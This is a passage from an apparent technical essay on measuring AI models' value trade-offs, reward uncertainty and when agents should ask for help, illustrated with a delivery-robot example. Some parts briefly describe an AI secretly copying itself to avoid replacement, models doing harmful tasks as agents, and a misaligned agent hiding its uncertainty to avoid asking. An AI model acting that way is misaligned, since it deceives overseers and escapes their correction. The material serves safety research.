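A correlation over a long list can also stay high when many outcomes change order. If we divide 50 outcomes into blocks of ten and swap the two halves of each block, every outcome moves five places, but the correlation with the original ranking is still 0.94. The list in this study ran from nuclear war to curing Alzheimer's disease, and a change of setting is unlikely to reverse outcomes that far apart. For Qwen3, the correlation between the two most different settings fell to 0.42 among the outcomes about human lives, which lie closer together.

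Developers can therefore be fairly confident that a model that ranks saving a life above receiving money in one of these settings will also do so in another. They can be much less confident about its choice between two outcomes of similar value, where the exchange rate determines which one it picks.

It is less clear that the shifts are mistakes. A model writing a Reddit post may be predicting what such a post would say, as a novelist writes lines for a character. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. They argue that, in either case, a rate measured in one setting gives limited assurance about the rate in another. That seems right for anyone using the measurement, but the distinction matters for the remedy. If the model's prediction of what the user expects has changed, clearer instructions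 might be enough.

### When a value and a superficial feature separate

Some mismatches arise because two features that always occurred together in training occur separately in deployment, as grass and private property did for the delivery robot. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which of two such features a language model relies on. It paired a value, such as avoiding harm, with a superficial preference, such as liking formal language.

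In one of their examples, a user choosing between AI tools for legal analysis repeatedly picks tools that avoid harm and adapt to their users over tools that correct past errors and always work the same way. These choices fit equally well with caring about avoiding harm and with liking adaptable software. The model then has to predict whether the user will choose a tool that avoids harm but doesn't adapt or one that corrects past errors and does adapt. If it predicts the first, it has generalized from the value of avoiding harm, and if it predicts the second, from the superficial preference for adaptable software.

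The test used 11 values and 20 pairs of superficial preferences, in areas such as health care and finance. The examples were in the prompt, so the models were not retrained. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the value in only 30% of about 105,000 trials, when guessing would have given 50%. Individual models ranged from 23% to 40%. Showing the models 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, since every example supported both explanations equally well. Overall, larger models followed the value slightly less often than smaller ones.

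Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the average only to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because they often mentioned the superficial features in their reasoning. Yet the models could match options to values accurately when the researchers named the values. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble inferring the value behind a series of choices.

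People did well on related tasks. They predicted the intended option in 91% of cases when they knew which value a user preferred, and matched the options correctly in 98% when they knew which combinations the two options stood for. This shows that the options expressed the intended values, but not that people would infer those values from the examples alone. Without knowing how often people would do so, it is hard to interpret 30% as a failure. Someone who sees a customer choose a formal assistant 40 times might reasonably expect her to choose a formal one again. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the reasonable prediction does not always follow the value, and think differences between models may be more informative than the raw score.

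The result still shows a clear lean in one direction on choices the examples left open. When a user could no longer have both the superficial feature and the value, an assistant with this lean would tend to keep the feature and give up the value. The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### More of a good thing

An exchange rate is useful beyond the exact choice that produced it only if it responds sensibly when the amounts change. Someone who accepts a four-step detour to save one cell of grass should also accept it to save two. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested language models for this kind of consistency. They took 100 statements from the earlier utility research and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, giving seven versions ordered by strength. They then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements,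 20 times each.

Given a series of increasingly good versions of a statement, a model should choose each version over the same alternative at least as often as the previous one. Across 16 versions of models, this held for the whole series in only 59.5% of cases. The highest score was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, and the lowest was 10.1%, for a model with only its initial training on text. Models could usually tell which of two versions was better when comparing them directly, picking the better one 97.3% of the time on average, but this knowledge did not reliably carry over to comparisons with something else.

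The strict test makes the models look more erratic than they are, because a single dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. If each of the six moves up the ladder had an independent 92% chance of going the right way, only about 61% of ladders would pass. Ajayi and colleagues also report that a curve that never falls fits the results closely, so the models mostly moved in the right direction, with some local reversals. But a model also passes if its choices don't respond to the improvements, because a flat line never falls. The curves for Claude Opus 4.6 were notably flat, which may partly explain its high score.

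Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4, with the smallest going from 25.3% to 58.2%, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. The middle version of GPT-5.4 did better than the largest, both with and without reasoning, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. Consistency also varied by subject. Without reasoning, it averaged 68% for statements about life and species but 38% for statements about personal freedom.

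### Return against risk

Investment gives a cleaner test, because every option can have the same two features. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered twelve models pairs of portfolios that differed in expected return μ and standard deviation σ, a measure of risk. They described each model's choices with the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here β is an exchange rate between return and risk. A model with β = 0 would care only about expected return, and a model with a higher β gives up more return to avoid risk. One example in the paper compares a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation to one with a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation. With returns written as decimals, the two are equally attractive when β is about 1.67. A model should choose the riskier portfolio if its β is below that value and the safer one if its β is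 above it.

Every model was averse to risk, but to different degrees, so an investor who leaves the choice to the model could get a different portfolio from each developer's model. The models almost always avoided portfolios that were worse in both respects, and they ranked the others consistently. The strength of their preferences was less stable. Moving an option to a different position in the list, or adding a third portfolio worse than the other two, could change it.

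Buchanan and Foster point out that this instability affects a model's choices only when the model is nearly indifferent between the options. A robot that values a cell of grass at about 4 steps would be nearly indifferent about the four-step detour. Moving the detour from second to first on a list of routes could then change its decision, even though the lawn and the distance are the same. The experiment tested only models that answered immediately with a single token, and reasoning first might reduce the effect.

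### How training history sets the rates

The language models in these studies answered questions, but Brown and Young trained maze agents that had to walk to the object they preferred. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. To find out where these preferences came from, Brown and Young built a model that predicts them from an agent's training history.

It describes the agent with a short list of hidden variables w. If φ lists the features of an object, such as "red" and "cross", the object's value is φ · Sw. The matrix S sets how quickly training changes the value of each feature, and how far training on one feature spills over to others. Training on a goal object with features φ raises that object's value towards a target 1/τ, which changes the hidden variables approximately to

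w + [ (1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² ] · Sᵀφ

The fraction contains the gap between the target and the object's current value, so the agent has little left to learn from an object it already values highly.

Suppose the target is 4, every feature starts at 0, and the network learns all features equally fast. An agent that trains on a red cross ends up valuing red at 2 and crosses at 2. If it then trains on a red plus sign, it already values the sign at 2 for being red. Training divides the missing 2 points equally between the two features, so red rises to 3 and the plus shape to only 1. An agent that trained only on the red plus sign would value both features at 2.

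Both agents seek the red plus equally well in their last stage of training. But when offered a choice between a red ring and a blue plus, the first agent should choose the red ring about 88% of the time, while the second has no preference. Their exchange rates between colour and shape differ because of an earlier training stage that only one of them went through.

Brown and Young saw this pattern in their real agents. When the two stages of training shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new feature gained less than it would have otherwise. Their model used 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents in the extended study. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it could predict the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the variation.

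Developers also train language models in several stages, but it is unknown whether the same arithmetic applies to them. The maze study used one type of network, one training algorithm and one run for each training history. Its agents made real choices, but all in the same kind of maze, so their consistency across new objects doesn't show that their exchange rates would stay the same in a different setting.

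### Do answers predict actions?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model's answers about described situations are poor evidence of what it would do as an agent. They define an agent as a language model inside a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools, a memory and a continuing stream of information. They criticize utility engineering, among other methods.

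Their argument rests on four differences between answering a questionnaire and acting as an agent. A questionnaire describes a situation in a few sentences and states the important facts, while an agent may have to find them among hundreds of messages. A questionnaire usually offers a few fixed answers, while an agent can combine many small actions. An agent also sees the results of its actions and can adjust. Finally, the agent's scaffold changes how the model reasons by prompting it to plan and giving it access to earlier notes.

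They illustrate the first difference with a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire, the model is told plainly that it will be replaced and that it could secretly copy itself, then asked whether it would. As an agent, it instead receives a jumble of office chat about lunch, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email announcing a new version, with no question to answer. Its answer to the questionnaire doesn't even show whether it would notice the email.

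Some evidence suggests that these differences matter. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents. In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in conversation but not when it acted as an agent. The two authors call the evidence preliminary. Most of it concerns harmful behaviour, so it doesn't show how much an exchange rate would change between a questionnaire and a real task.

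Mazeika and colleagues can reply that their utilities predict more than answers of "A" or "B". They also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. A simple statistical tool also predicted a model's utilities from its internal activity, with greater accuracy in larger models. These results make it less likely that the utilities are just a product of the multiple-choice format.

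However, a model that names a painting is still answering a question about an imaginary fire. The test also checks only whether the model picks its top option, and it could do that even if its exchange rates were quite different.

The case for questionnaires is stronger where answering questions is the model's job. A customer who asks a chatbot to pick one of two portfolios is using it much as Buchanan and Foster did. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that well-designed questionnaires may be valid for specific risks in chats. Their objection applies fully when the same model manages the customer's brokerage account for a year.

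### What would count as a test of real choices

According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, a valid test must put agents in realistic situations where they can actually behave badly, and observe what they do. A test of exchange rates must also make the agent give up a measurable amount of one outcome to get another.

A delivery company could do this in simulation. The agent would receive a map, a timetable and messages from customers, and would have to discover that the shortest route crosses a lawn. The testers would lengthen the detour around the lawn one step at a time and record when the agent starts to cross the grass. They would then repeat the test with a different map program, a busier schedule or a longer history of earlier deliveries. If the agent first crosses at four steps in one setting and at six in another, its exchange rate has changed.

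The testers also need to know that their test can detect an exchange rate. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest trying it on *model organisms*, systems deliberately trained to behave in a known way. Buchanan and Foster made something similar when they fine-tuned a model to match preset levels of risk aversion with high precision. A good test should recover those levels. If it didn't, that might be because a preference trained into single-token answers doesn't carry over to an agent's actions, so the testers would also need agents trained on actual trades.

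An agent's exchange rate can change between settings and still match what customers want. Customers may want the robot to protect the lawn on an ordinary day but cross it with an urgent delivery of medicine. The testers would therefore have to ask customers for their own rates in each setting and compare them with the agent's. An agent that keeps the same rate everywhere could fail this comparison. None of the language model studies described here includes such a comparison.

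## Should a system that finds a mismatch average, hedge or ask?

A robot that finds its training left a choice open can act on the average of its candidate reward functions, hedge against the ones under which it would do the most damage, or ask someone. Two robots with the same information can do opposite things if they follow different rules.

### Three rules at one flower bed

Suppose the delivery robot meets its first flower bed, and going round it takes 9 extra steps. The robot has three candidate reward functions, which it considers equally likely. Under them, trampling the bed is as bad as 0, 4 or 20 extra steps. The last column gives each choice's largest regret, where regret is how much worse the choice is than the better route under the same reward function.

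| | Bed costs 0 | Bed costs 4 | Bed costs 20 | Average cost | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0 | 4 | 20 | 8 | 20 | 11 |
| Go round | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A robot that minimizes the average loss crosses the bed, because crossing averages 8 and going round averages 9. A robot that plans for the worst case goes round, because the loss from crossing could reach 20. Minimax regret, which also works as a training method, leads to going round too, because going round could turn out at most 9 steps worse than crossing, while crossing could turn out 11 steps worse than going round.

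If the highest possible penalty for crossing is 12 steps instead of 20, the two cautious rules lead to different choices. The worst-case planner still goes round, since 12 is more than 9. A robot that minimizes regret crosses, because its largest regret from crossing is now only 3 steps, while the detour would waste 9 if nobody minds about the flowers. The worst-case planner ignores that possible waste. With the other two penalties kept at 0 and 4, the worst-case planner goes round when the highest penalty is above 9 steps, the regret minimizer when it is above 18 and the averager when it is above 23.

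All three rules need information that training didn't provide. The averager needs probabilities, which for flowers come entirely from the prior. If the robot gave the 20-step penalty a probability of 39% instead of 33%, and split the rest equally, it would go around the bed. The cautious rules don't use probabilities, but they depend on the most extreme candidate. One far-fetched reward function that put a 1,000-step penalty on the bed would send both cautious robots around it, even if that function had a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

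### When acting on the average makes sense

Many people who distrust averaging have Goodhart's law in mind, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once someone optimizes hard for it. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) argues that optimizing hard for an uncertain objective is sometimes right.

He imagines a robot that can move between a left square, a middle square and a right square. One candidate reward function gives a point for each turn on the left square, and the other gives a point for each turn on the right. The robot gives them probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%. It gets the highest average score by going left and staying there forever, so a tiny difference in probability means it never scores a point under the second function.

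Someone who wants the robot on the right should prefer that it commit to the likelier function, even though this seems unfair to her, if she has to choose its rule before she knows which function it will find more likely. Suppose the two functions have equal chances of coming out ahead. If the robot commits, she has an even chance of getting a point every turn and an even chance of getting none, which averages half a point per turn. If it moves back and forth between the ends, it spends half its time in the middle and she gets a point only every fourth turn. The same reasoning applies to someone who wants the robot on the left.

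This argument applies to a robot that can't find out more, and Armstrong attaches conditions to it. The robot has to use the whole mixture of reward functions, not just the most likely one. If there is a 60% probability that crossing a flower bed is as bad as walking 4 extra steps, and a 40% probability that it is as bad as walking 20, then crossing is better than a 9-step detour under the more likely function. Averaged over both functions, however, crossing is as bad as walking 10.4 extra steps, so the detour is better.

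The mixture also has to include the right reward function and not give it an unfairly low probability. Armstrong thinks this is the hardest condition to guarantee. A robot that had considered only that a flower bed might be worth 0 or 4 steps would trample one worth 20 under any of the three rules, even the most cautious. Even if the right function is in the mixture, a robot that prefers simple explanations may underrate it, because what people want is seldom simple. For example, "flowers matter a lot in bloom and hardly at all in winter" is more complicated than "flowers never matter".

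The candidates must also share a scale. Multiplying a reward function by 100 doesn't change which route it favours, but it changes the average. Suppose the function that makes the bed cost 20 steps is expressed in hundredths of a step. Crossing then costs 2,000 under that function and going round costs 900. The average cost is now 668 for crossing and 306 for going round, so the robot goes round, even though the ranking of the two routes under each candidate hasn't changed.

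A similar problem arises when one candidate is much easier to satisfy than another. Increasing a variable labelled "humans have flourishing lives" is much easier than giving people flourishing lives, so a system that averages the two will put most of its effort into the variable. Armstrong's remedy for both problems is to *normalize* the candidates, which means rescaling them to comparable ranges. He says the standard ways of doing this each introduce small distortions.

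Finally, if people's real preferences have diminishing returns, the candidates have to include them. Armstrong changes his example so that after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1) points, which is about 0.13 after a thousand turns and 0.07 after a million. This slow decline is enough to make the robot keep returning to both squares, whatever probabilities it started with, provided that neither is zero and that the robot discounts the future. Armstrong suspects that people fear extreme optimization largely because their preferences have diminishing returns. They know that a world with twice as much friendship and no fun would be worse than one with both, but they analyse the problem with linear rewards, which treat the two worlds as equal.

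The rate at which returns diminish may be hard to learn. A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that getting it wrong would cause a milder version of the same problem, and that candidates with slowly diminishing returns would dominate the average. The reply was to normalize those too, which again depends on choosing a good method.

Averaging is safer when a compromise is available. Suppose the robot can also walk along the edge of the flower bed, which takes 3 extra steps and tramples a quarter of the flowers. If the damage is counted in steps, the total is 3, 4 or 8, depending on the true reward function. This route has the lowest average (5), the lowest worst case (8) and the lowest maximum regret (3), so the robot takes it under all three rules. Armstrong also describes the opposite case, where the best outcome under one candidate reward function is actively harmful under the other.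 A robot that averages will cause that harm if the first candidate is slightly more likely.

### A mixture that avoids extremes

For cases where an extreme choice would be dangerous, Armstrong has proposed a *conservative mixture*, which adds the logarithms of the rewards:

R = log(R₁) + log(R₂)

The logarithm falls without limit as a reward approaches zero, so no amount of success under one candidate can make up for total failure under the other. His example is a system that learned from videos of happy people and can't tell whether its goal is to make people happy or to make videos of happy people. If it maximizes this mixture, it will make a lot of videos but also make a lot of people happy.

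If the system has a fixed budget and each reward is proportional to the share of the budget spent on it, ordinary averaging puts the whole budget into the likelier goal, even at 50.1% against 49.9%. Maximizing the probability-weighted average of the logarithms of the rewards instead gives each goal a share equal to its probability, so the two get 50.1% and 49.9% of the budget. The right goal is then sure to get about half of the budget, but the rest goes to the wrong one.

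The conservative mixture also removes the problem of scale, because multiplying R₁ by 100 adds the same constant to the score of every option. But it needs a meaningful zero, since only positive numbers have logarithms. At the flower bed, we could count a completed delivery as worth some number of steps and subtract the losses. The robot goes round the bed if a delivery is worth 40 steps, but crosses it if a delivery is worth 100, because a loss of 20 is then proportionally smaller. The designers would have to decide what a delivery is worth before using the rule.

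In Armstrong's CoinRun experiment, the agent that averaged two hypotheses got the coin less often than one that had some extra practice and learned from a person which hypothesis was right. Averaging is most useful when no such information is available. In the discussion of his post, Armstrong agreed that things will go wrong if a system acts as if it can't learn more about its objective when it can.

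### What an answer is worth

If the delivery robot knew the true penalty for crossing the flower bed, it would cross when the penalty was 0 or 4 steps and go round when it was 20. It would then lose (0 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.33, steps on average. Without knowing, it loses at least 8 on average. An answer is therefore worth up to 3.67 steps to a robot that averages. The robot should ask a customer if asking takes as long as two steps, but cross without asking if it takes as long as five.

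The same answer has a different value under the other two rules. A robot that minimizes its largest regret would use up to 9 steps to ask, because after asking it can regret only those steps. A strict worst-case planner wouldn't use any. In its worst case, the answer is that crossing the bed counts as 20 steps, so it goes round as it would have done anyway and has wasted the steps it used to ask. This is a serious fault in worst-case planning as a complete rule for behaviour, because it gives a robot no reason to find out whether it needs to avoid the flowers.

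Answers are worth more when the robot can reuse them. If it passes the bed 100 times and one answer covers every trip, asking is worth up to 367 steps. Most customers would probably rather answer one question than have a robot spend months trampling their flowers or walking round them unnecessarily. If the choice won't recur and a mistake would do little harm, asking may not be worthwhile, and acting on the average is reasonable.

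### Why trial and error gives no guarantee

A robot that asks about every new situation is hardly autonomous. Ideally, a robot would ask often at first, learn from the answers and gradually need less help. Most guarantees that researchers have proved for learning agents assume that the agent can recover from any mistake.

Formal guarantees for learning agents usually concern total regret over a long period, meaning the reward an agent loses compared with some reference policy. An agent meets the standard if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. It can achieve this by trying everything, because early disasters count for less and less as time goes on. Plaut illustrates the danger of this approach with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to Heaven, where every later step earns 1 point, and the other leads to Hell, where every later step earns 0. The agent can't leave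 either place, and it doesn't know which action is which. Trying one to find out may trap it in Hell, but it may miss Heaven if it tries neither.

Some agents ask for help once they are in trouble. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained agents on control tasks to detect and avoid states they can't get out of alone, and to call for help if they entered one anyway. These agents needed less practice and fewer interventions than agents trained with existing methods. Asking for help afterwards is useful when someone can undo the damage, such as by putting back an object that a robot arm has pushed off a table, but an agent has to ask before it acts if nobody could repair the damage.

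### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out conditions under which an agent can do this safely. At each of T steps, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. Every action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe at that step, where a catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The agent's chance of getting through all T steps is the product

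μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

Because the chances multiply, a 1% risk at each of 100 steps leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the agent's total chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's as the number of steps, T, grows. They also require the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor to fall towards zero. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's actions.

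To learn anything from one situation about another, the agent needs some connection between them. They assume *local generalization*, which limits the harm from using the mentor's advice in a similar situation. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′,

| μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

where L is a fixed number. The delivery robot's detours fit this assumption well if we measure harm in steps. Suppose a cell of grass is really worth 5 steps. The mentor crosses when the detour takes six steps and goes round when it takes four. If the robot copies the first decision in the second situation, it loses only 1 step, because mistakes close to the true exchange rate are cheap. But if its sensors barely distinguish a flower bed from a lawn, two situations can be almost the same distance apart as two lawns and need very different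 treatment.

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections where the safe action may differ, and the agent can't learn anything about one section from advice about another.

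For example, take a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns about at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it is wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but with so many of them, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 50,000.

The positive result therefore limits how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The agent is given a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and this class must be simple enough to learn when there are no catastrophes. One standard measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "cross if the detour is longer than g steps" have a VC dimension of 1, whatever values g can take. With this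 measure, the proof also requires situations to vary somewhat at random, so that an adversary can't keep choosing the hardest ones. Limiting the Littlestone dimension instead is stricter and removes the need for randomness, but that dimension can be infinite even for threshold rules as simple as this one.

The algorithm has two parts. The first keeps a weight for each candidate policy and proposes an action from a policy drawn according to those weights. It occasionally asks the mentor at random, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently from her. The second part checks each proposed action before the agent takes it, by finding the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor and does what she does.

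Learning from random questions limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be. If the agent accepts distances up to ε, one mistake adds at most L · ε to the risk. If the designers choose a smaller ε for longer runs, both the total added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question can approach zero.

The distance check asks some questions that a robot comparing compatible reward functions could answer itself. Suppose the mentor has gone round the grass for a two-step detour and crossed it for a six-step one, and the robot acts without asking only when a new detour is within one step of one it has seen. It will ask about a four-step detour, as it should. But it will also ask about an eight-step detour, although crossing is clearly right there if a cell of grass has a fixed worth. It asks because the algorithm doesn't represent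 the mentor's choices as a trade-off between grass and steps.

### Doing the job as well as the mentor

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may not be much use, so Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards in a world with irreversible changes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can. The agent acts in a world with infinitely many states, some of which it can never leave, and nobody resets it after a mistake.

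They also use a stricter definition of regret than much of the earlier work does. The earlier definition compares the agent with a reference policy only in the states the agent reaches. An agent that had walked into Hell would pass that comparison, since every action there is equally bad. The new definition starts the agent and the mentor in the same state and lets them act separately. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, almost the largest possible.

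The proof splits this regret into the part from ending up in worse states than the mentor and the part from choosing worse actions in the states the agent does reach. The guarantee against catastrophe bounds both. It holds simultaneously for every measure of harm that satisfies local generalization, because the agent never observes harm and so can't behave differently under different measures. Plaut and colleagues can therefore count a mistaken move into an inescapable state as harm and apply the same bound. The total regret is at most T + 1 times the earlier bound on harm. Since that bound shrinks as T grows, the average regret per step goes to zero. The rate of asking also goes to zero.

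The rate of asking can fall very slowly. If n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, the bound on the share of steps with questions shrinks roughly in proportion to

1 / T^(1/(2n+2))

If we ignore constant factors, this comes to about 3% over a million steps when n = 1, but 53% when n = 10 and over 99% when n = 1,000. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is barely noticeable in high dimensions. Their agent starts with no knowledge, and they expect that an initial set of examples would let it ask far fewer questions.

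The agent must also calculate the distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. The detectors that researchers tried on CoinRun were far from perfect, and Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The proof does show that safe learning is possible in principle even when some mistakes are irreversible, if the agent has a mentor and can reliably tell which situations are familiar.

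### Mentors who are slow, busy or wrong

In the proofs, the mentor is always available and answers at once. Plaut accepts that real people may be too slow and says an agent should act cautiously until help arrives, for example by doing nothing. That works for a delivery robot beside a flower bed, but a car on a motorway can't simply stop where it is.

The number of questions is another difficulty. If 1,000 robots each make 200 choices a day and ask for help with 3% of them, their supervisors have to answer 6,000 questions a day. At 20 seconds each, that takes 33 hours. Plaut argues that asking still needs far less labour than constant supervision, and that in high-stakes work nobody should deploy agents that people can't at least partly supervise. He admits that companies may be under commercial pressure to deploy such agents anyway.

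The mentor can also be wrong. If a customer recommends the wrong route one time in five, her answer about the flower bed is worth 2 steps instead of 3.67, and it becomes worthless if she is wrong 44% of the time. The theoretical guarantees don't require a perfect mentor, but they ensure only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. If she tramples flower beds, the agent will learn to trample them too. For high-stakes uses, Plaut and colleagues think the mentor should be almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application without such a mentor. Earlier work by Kosoy, described in the follow-up paper, shows that an agent can eventually outperform its mentor if she takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, but this result assumes a finite number of states and hypotheses about the world.

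Changes of mind are harder to handle, because the mentor's policy in these models never changes. After a drought, the customers may want the robot to stay off lawns they used to let it cross. They told it to cross in many similar cases, so it has almost stopped asking about lawns. The method aims to reduce questions in this way, but here the robot would be left following outdated advice. Designers could have it forget old answers or repeat some questions regularly, but its rate of asking would then no longer fall to zero.

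Some questions are also hard to put into words. A robot can show a customer a picture of a flower bed, but a more advanced system may find that one of its abstract concepts has split into two, neither of which matches anything people have a name for. It would have to work out how to explain the difference, and if it left out the important part, the person could confidently answer the wrong question.

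### Systems that have no reason to ask

All of this assumes that the system cooperates. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He replies that he intends the method for training, which may continue after deployment, rather than for catching bad behaviour in a finished system. Designers would make the agent uncertain about its true objective from the start. The agent would then have its own reason to ask, because an answer would help it pursue that objective.

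The strength of that reason depends on how uncertain the agent remains. The delivery robot that considers all three penalties for the flower bed equally likely would take up to 3.67 extra steps to get an answer. If training had left it 95% sure that flowers don't matter, with the rest split equally between penalties of 4 and 20 steps, it would take less than a third of a step. If it were completely sure, it would take none. A robot could therefore stop asking because training had made it confident of the wrong thing, without any intention to deceive. Plaut's reply works only if training leaves the right objectives among those the agent considers possible, which is the condition that Armstrong found hardest to guarantee for averaging.

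The theoretical algorithm's distance check doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. It runs before every action and triggers a question whenever the nearest relevant advice is too far away, even if every candidate policy would choose the same action. This protects against a confident but wrong agent only if the distances are trustworthy. On CoinRun, detectors that relied on the agent's own representation failed to detect that the coin had moved. Designers who want a request for help to work even when the agent's goals are wrong therefore have to base it on something those goals didn't shape.

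## Why should the fallback be fixed in advance?

A *fallback* is a behaviour that designers choose before deployment for the system to adopt when it finds a mismatch. For example, the system might stop, hand over to a person or follow a simple trusted policy. Designers could instead let the system choose its response when the mismatch occurs, since it will then know more about the situation than they did. Several arguments still favour fixing the fallback in advance, but they vary in strength and don't all require designers to fix the same thing.

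### Using suspect rates to choose the response

Choosing a response is itself a trade-off. At the flower bed, an answer from the customer is worth up to 3.67 steps to a robot that averages its three candidate reward functions. Suppose she would mind being asked no more than she would mind one extra step. But the robot's training customers all worked night shifts, so it learned that disturbing someone is as bad as 12 steps. It notices that the choice is open, compares 3.67 with 12, and drives over the flowers without asking. It detected the mismatch but used another exchange rate from the same training to decide how to respond.

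A fixed instruction to ask would avoid the robot's mistake. It could still be wrong in other ways, since the designers also have to judge how much questions bother people. But they can take time over that judgement, test it and revise it after complaints. Fixing the response in advance doesn't help if the designers make the same mistake as the robot.

The argument applies only if the wrong rate affects the response. A robot that is unsure only about grass and steps can safely use its other rates to decide whether to phone the customer or the depot. But the robot may not know which rates are wrong. In the example, nothing in its training cast doubt on the 12. Designers therefore have good reason to make the response depend on as few learned rates as possible, but this doesn't require a single fixed action for every mismatch.

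### Why doubt alone doesn't make a robot careful

We might expect a robot that knows it is unsure to be careful anyway. In the appendix to *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it won't be if it maximizes expected reward. If the robot gives probability pᵢ to the weights wᵢ, the expected reward of a path ξ is

Σ pᵢ (wᵢ·φ(ξ)) = (Σ pᵢwᵢ)·φ(ξ)

The right-hand side is the reward that a robot would calculate if it were certain that the true weights equalled the average weights. The robot therefore treats a flower bed whose penalty is equally likely to be 0, 4 or 20 steps the same as one whose penalty is certain to be 8. It also does so if the three equally likely outcomes are penalties of 0, 0 and 24, or a penalty of 124, no penalty and a bonus of 100. In every case, the robot crosses the bed to avoid a nine-step detour and goes round if the detour takes seven steps.

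This is a mathematical identity that holds when the robot maximizes expected reward and has no chance to learn more before it acts, so the only way to avoid it is to change one of those conditions. If the candidate reward functions have diminishing returns, the robot does spread its efforts, but it would do so in the same way if it were certain of the averaged function. Designers who want doubt to produce caution have to add something, such as a rule that penalizes large possible losses, a way for the robot to ask, or a fixed instruction. The addition doesn't have to prescribe an action, since a robot that minimizes its largest possible regret, for example, still works out its route on the spot.

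### The hidden default in worst-case planning

Worst-case planning does take uncertainty into account, but it needs some outcome to count as zero. The choice of zero makes no difference to a robot that maximizes expected reward, because adding the same features φ₀ to every path changes every expected score equally. A worst-case planner scores each path by its lowest value under any of the candidate reward weights wᵢ. Adding φ₀ changes a path's value under each candidate by wᵢ·φ₀, which differs between candidates, so the ranking of paths can change.

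Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. If we subtract the second action's features from both, the second action scores zero under every candidate. The planner then chooses it unless the first action scores higher under every candidate. If we subtract the first action's features instead, the planner favours the first in the same way.

The three candidates for the flower bed, with penalties of 0, 4 and 20 steps and a nine-step detour, show how much this matters:

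| Outcome that counts as zero | Worst score for crossing | Worst score for going round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| no extra steps and no damage | −20 | −9 | go round |
| going round | −11 | 0 | go round |
| crossing | 0 | −9 | cross |

The robot has the same information in all three rows. If crossing is scored as zero, the planner's caution counts against leaving the flowers alone, because the detour might waste nine steps.

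Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, each of which gives the robot a different default:

- The *initial state* counts as zero. A robot that is very unsure about rewards then tries to stay where it is.
- The *average features from training* count as zero. The robot then tries to match what it would have experienced by following the written reward on the training map.
- Each candidate's scores are relative to the *other available paths*. The planner subtracts log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ, which controls for how much reward the map offers under that candidate. It then looks for a path that compares fairly well with the alternatives under all of them.

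The training average did best in a preliminary comparison. The researchers think this is because the training and test maps were so similar. The lava was new, but the robot could usually still find a path like those from training. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation. That seems sensible, because matching the training average helps little when no available route resembles one from training.

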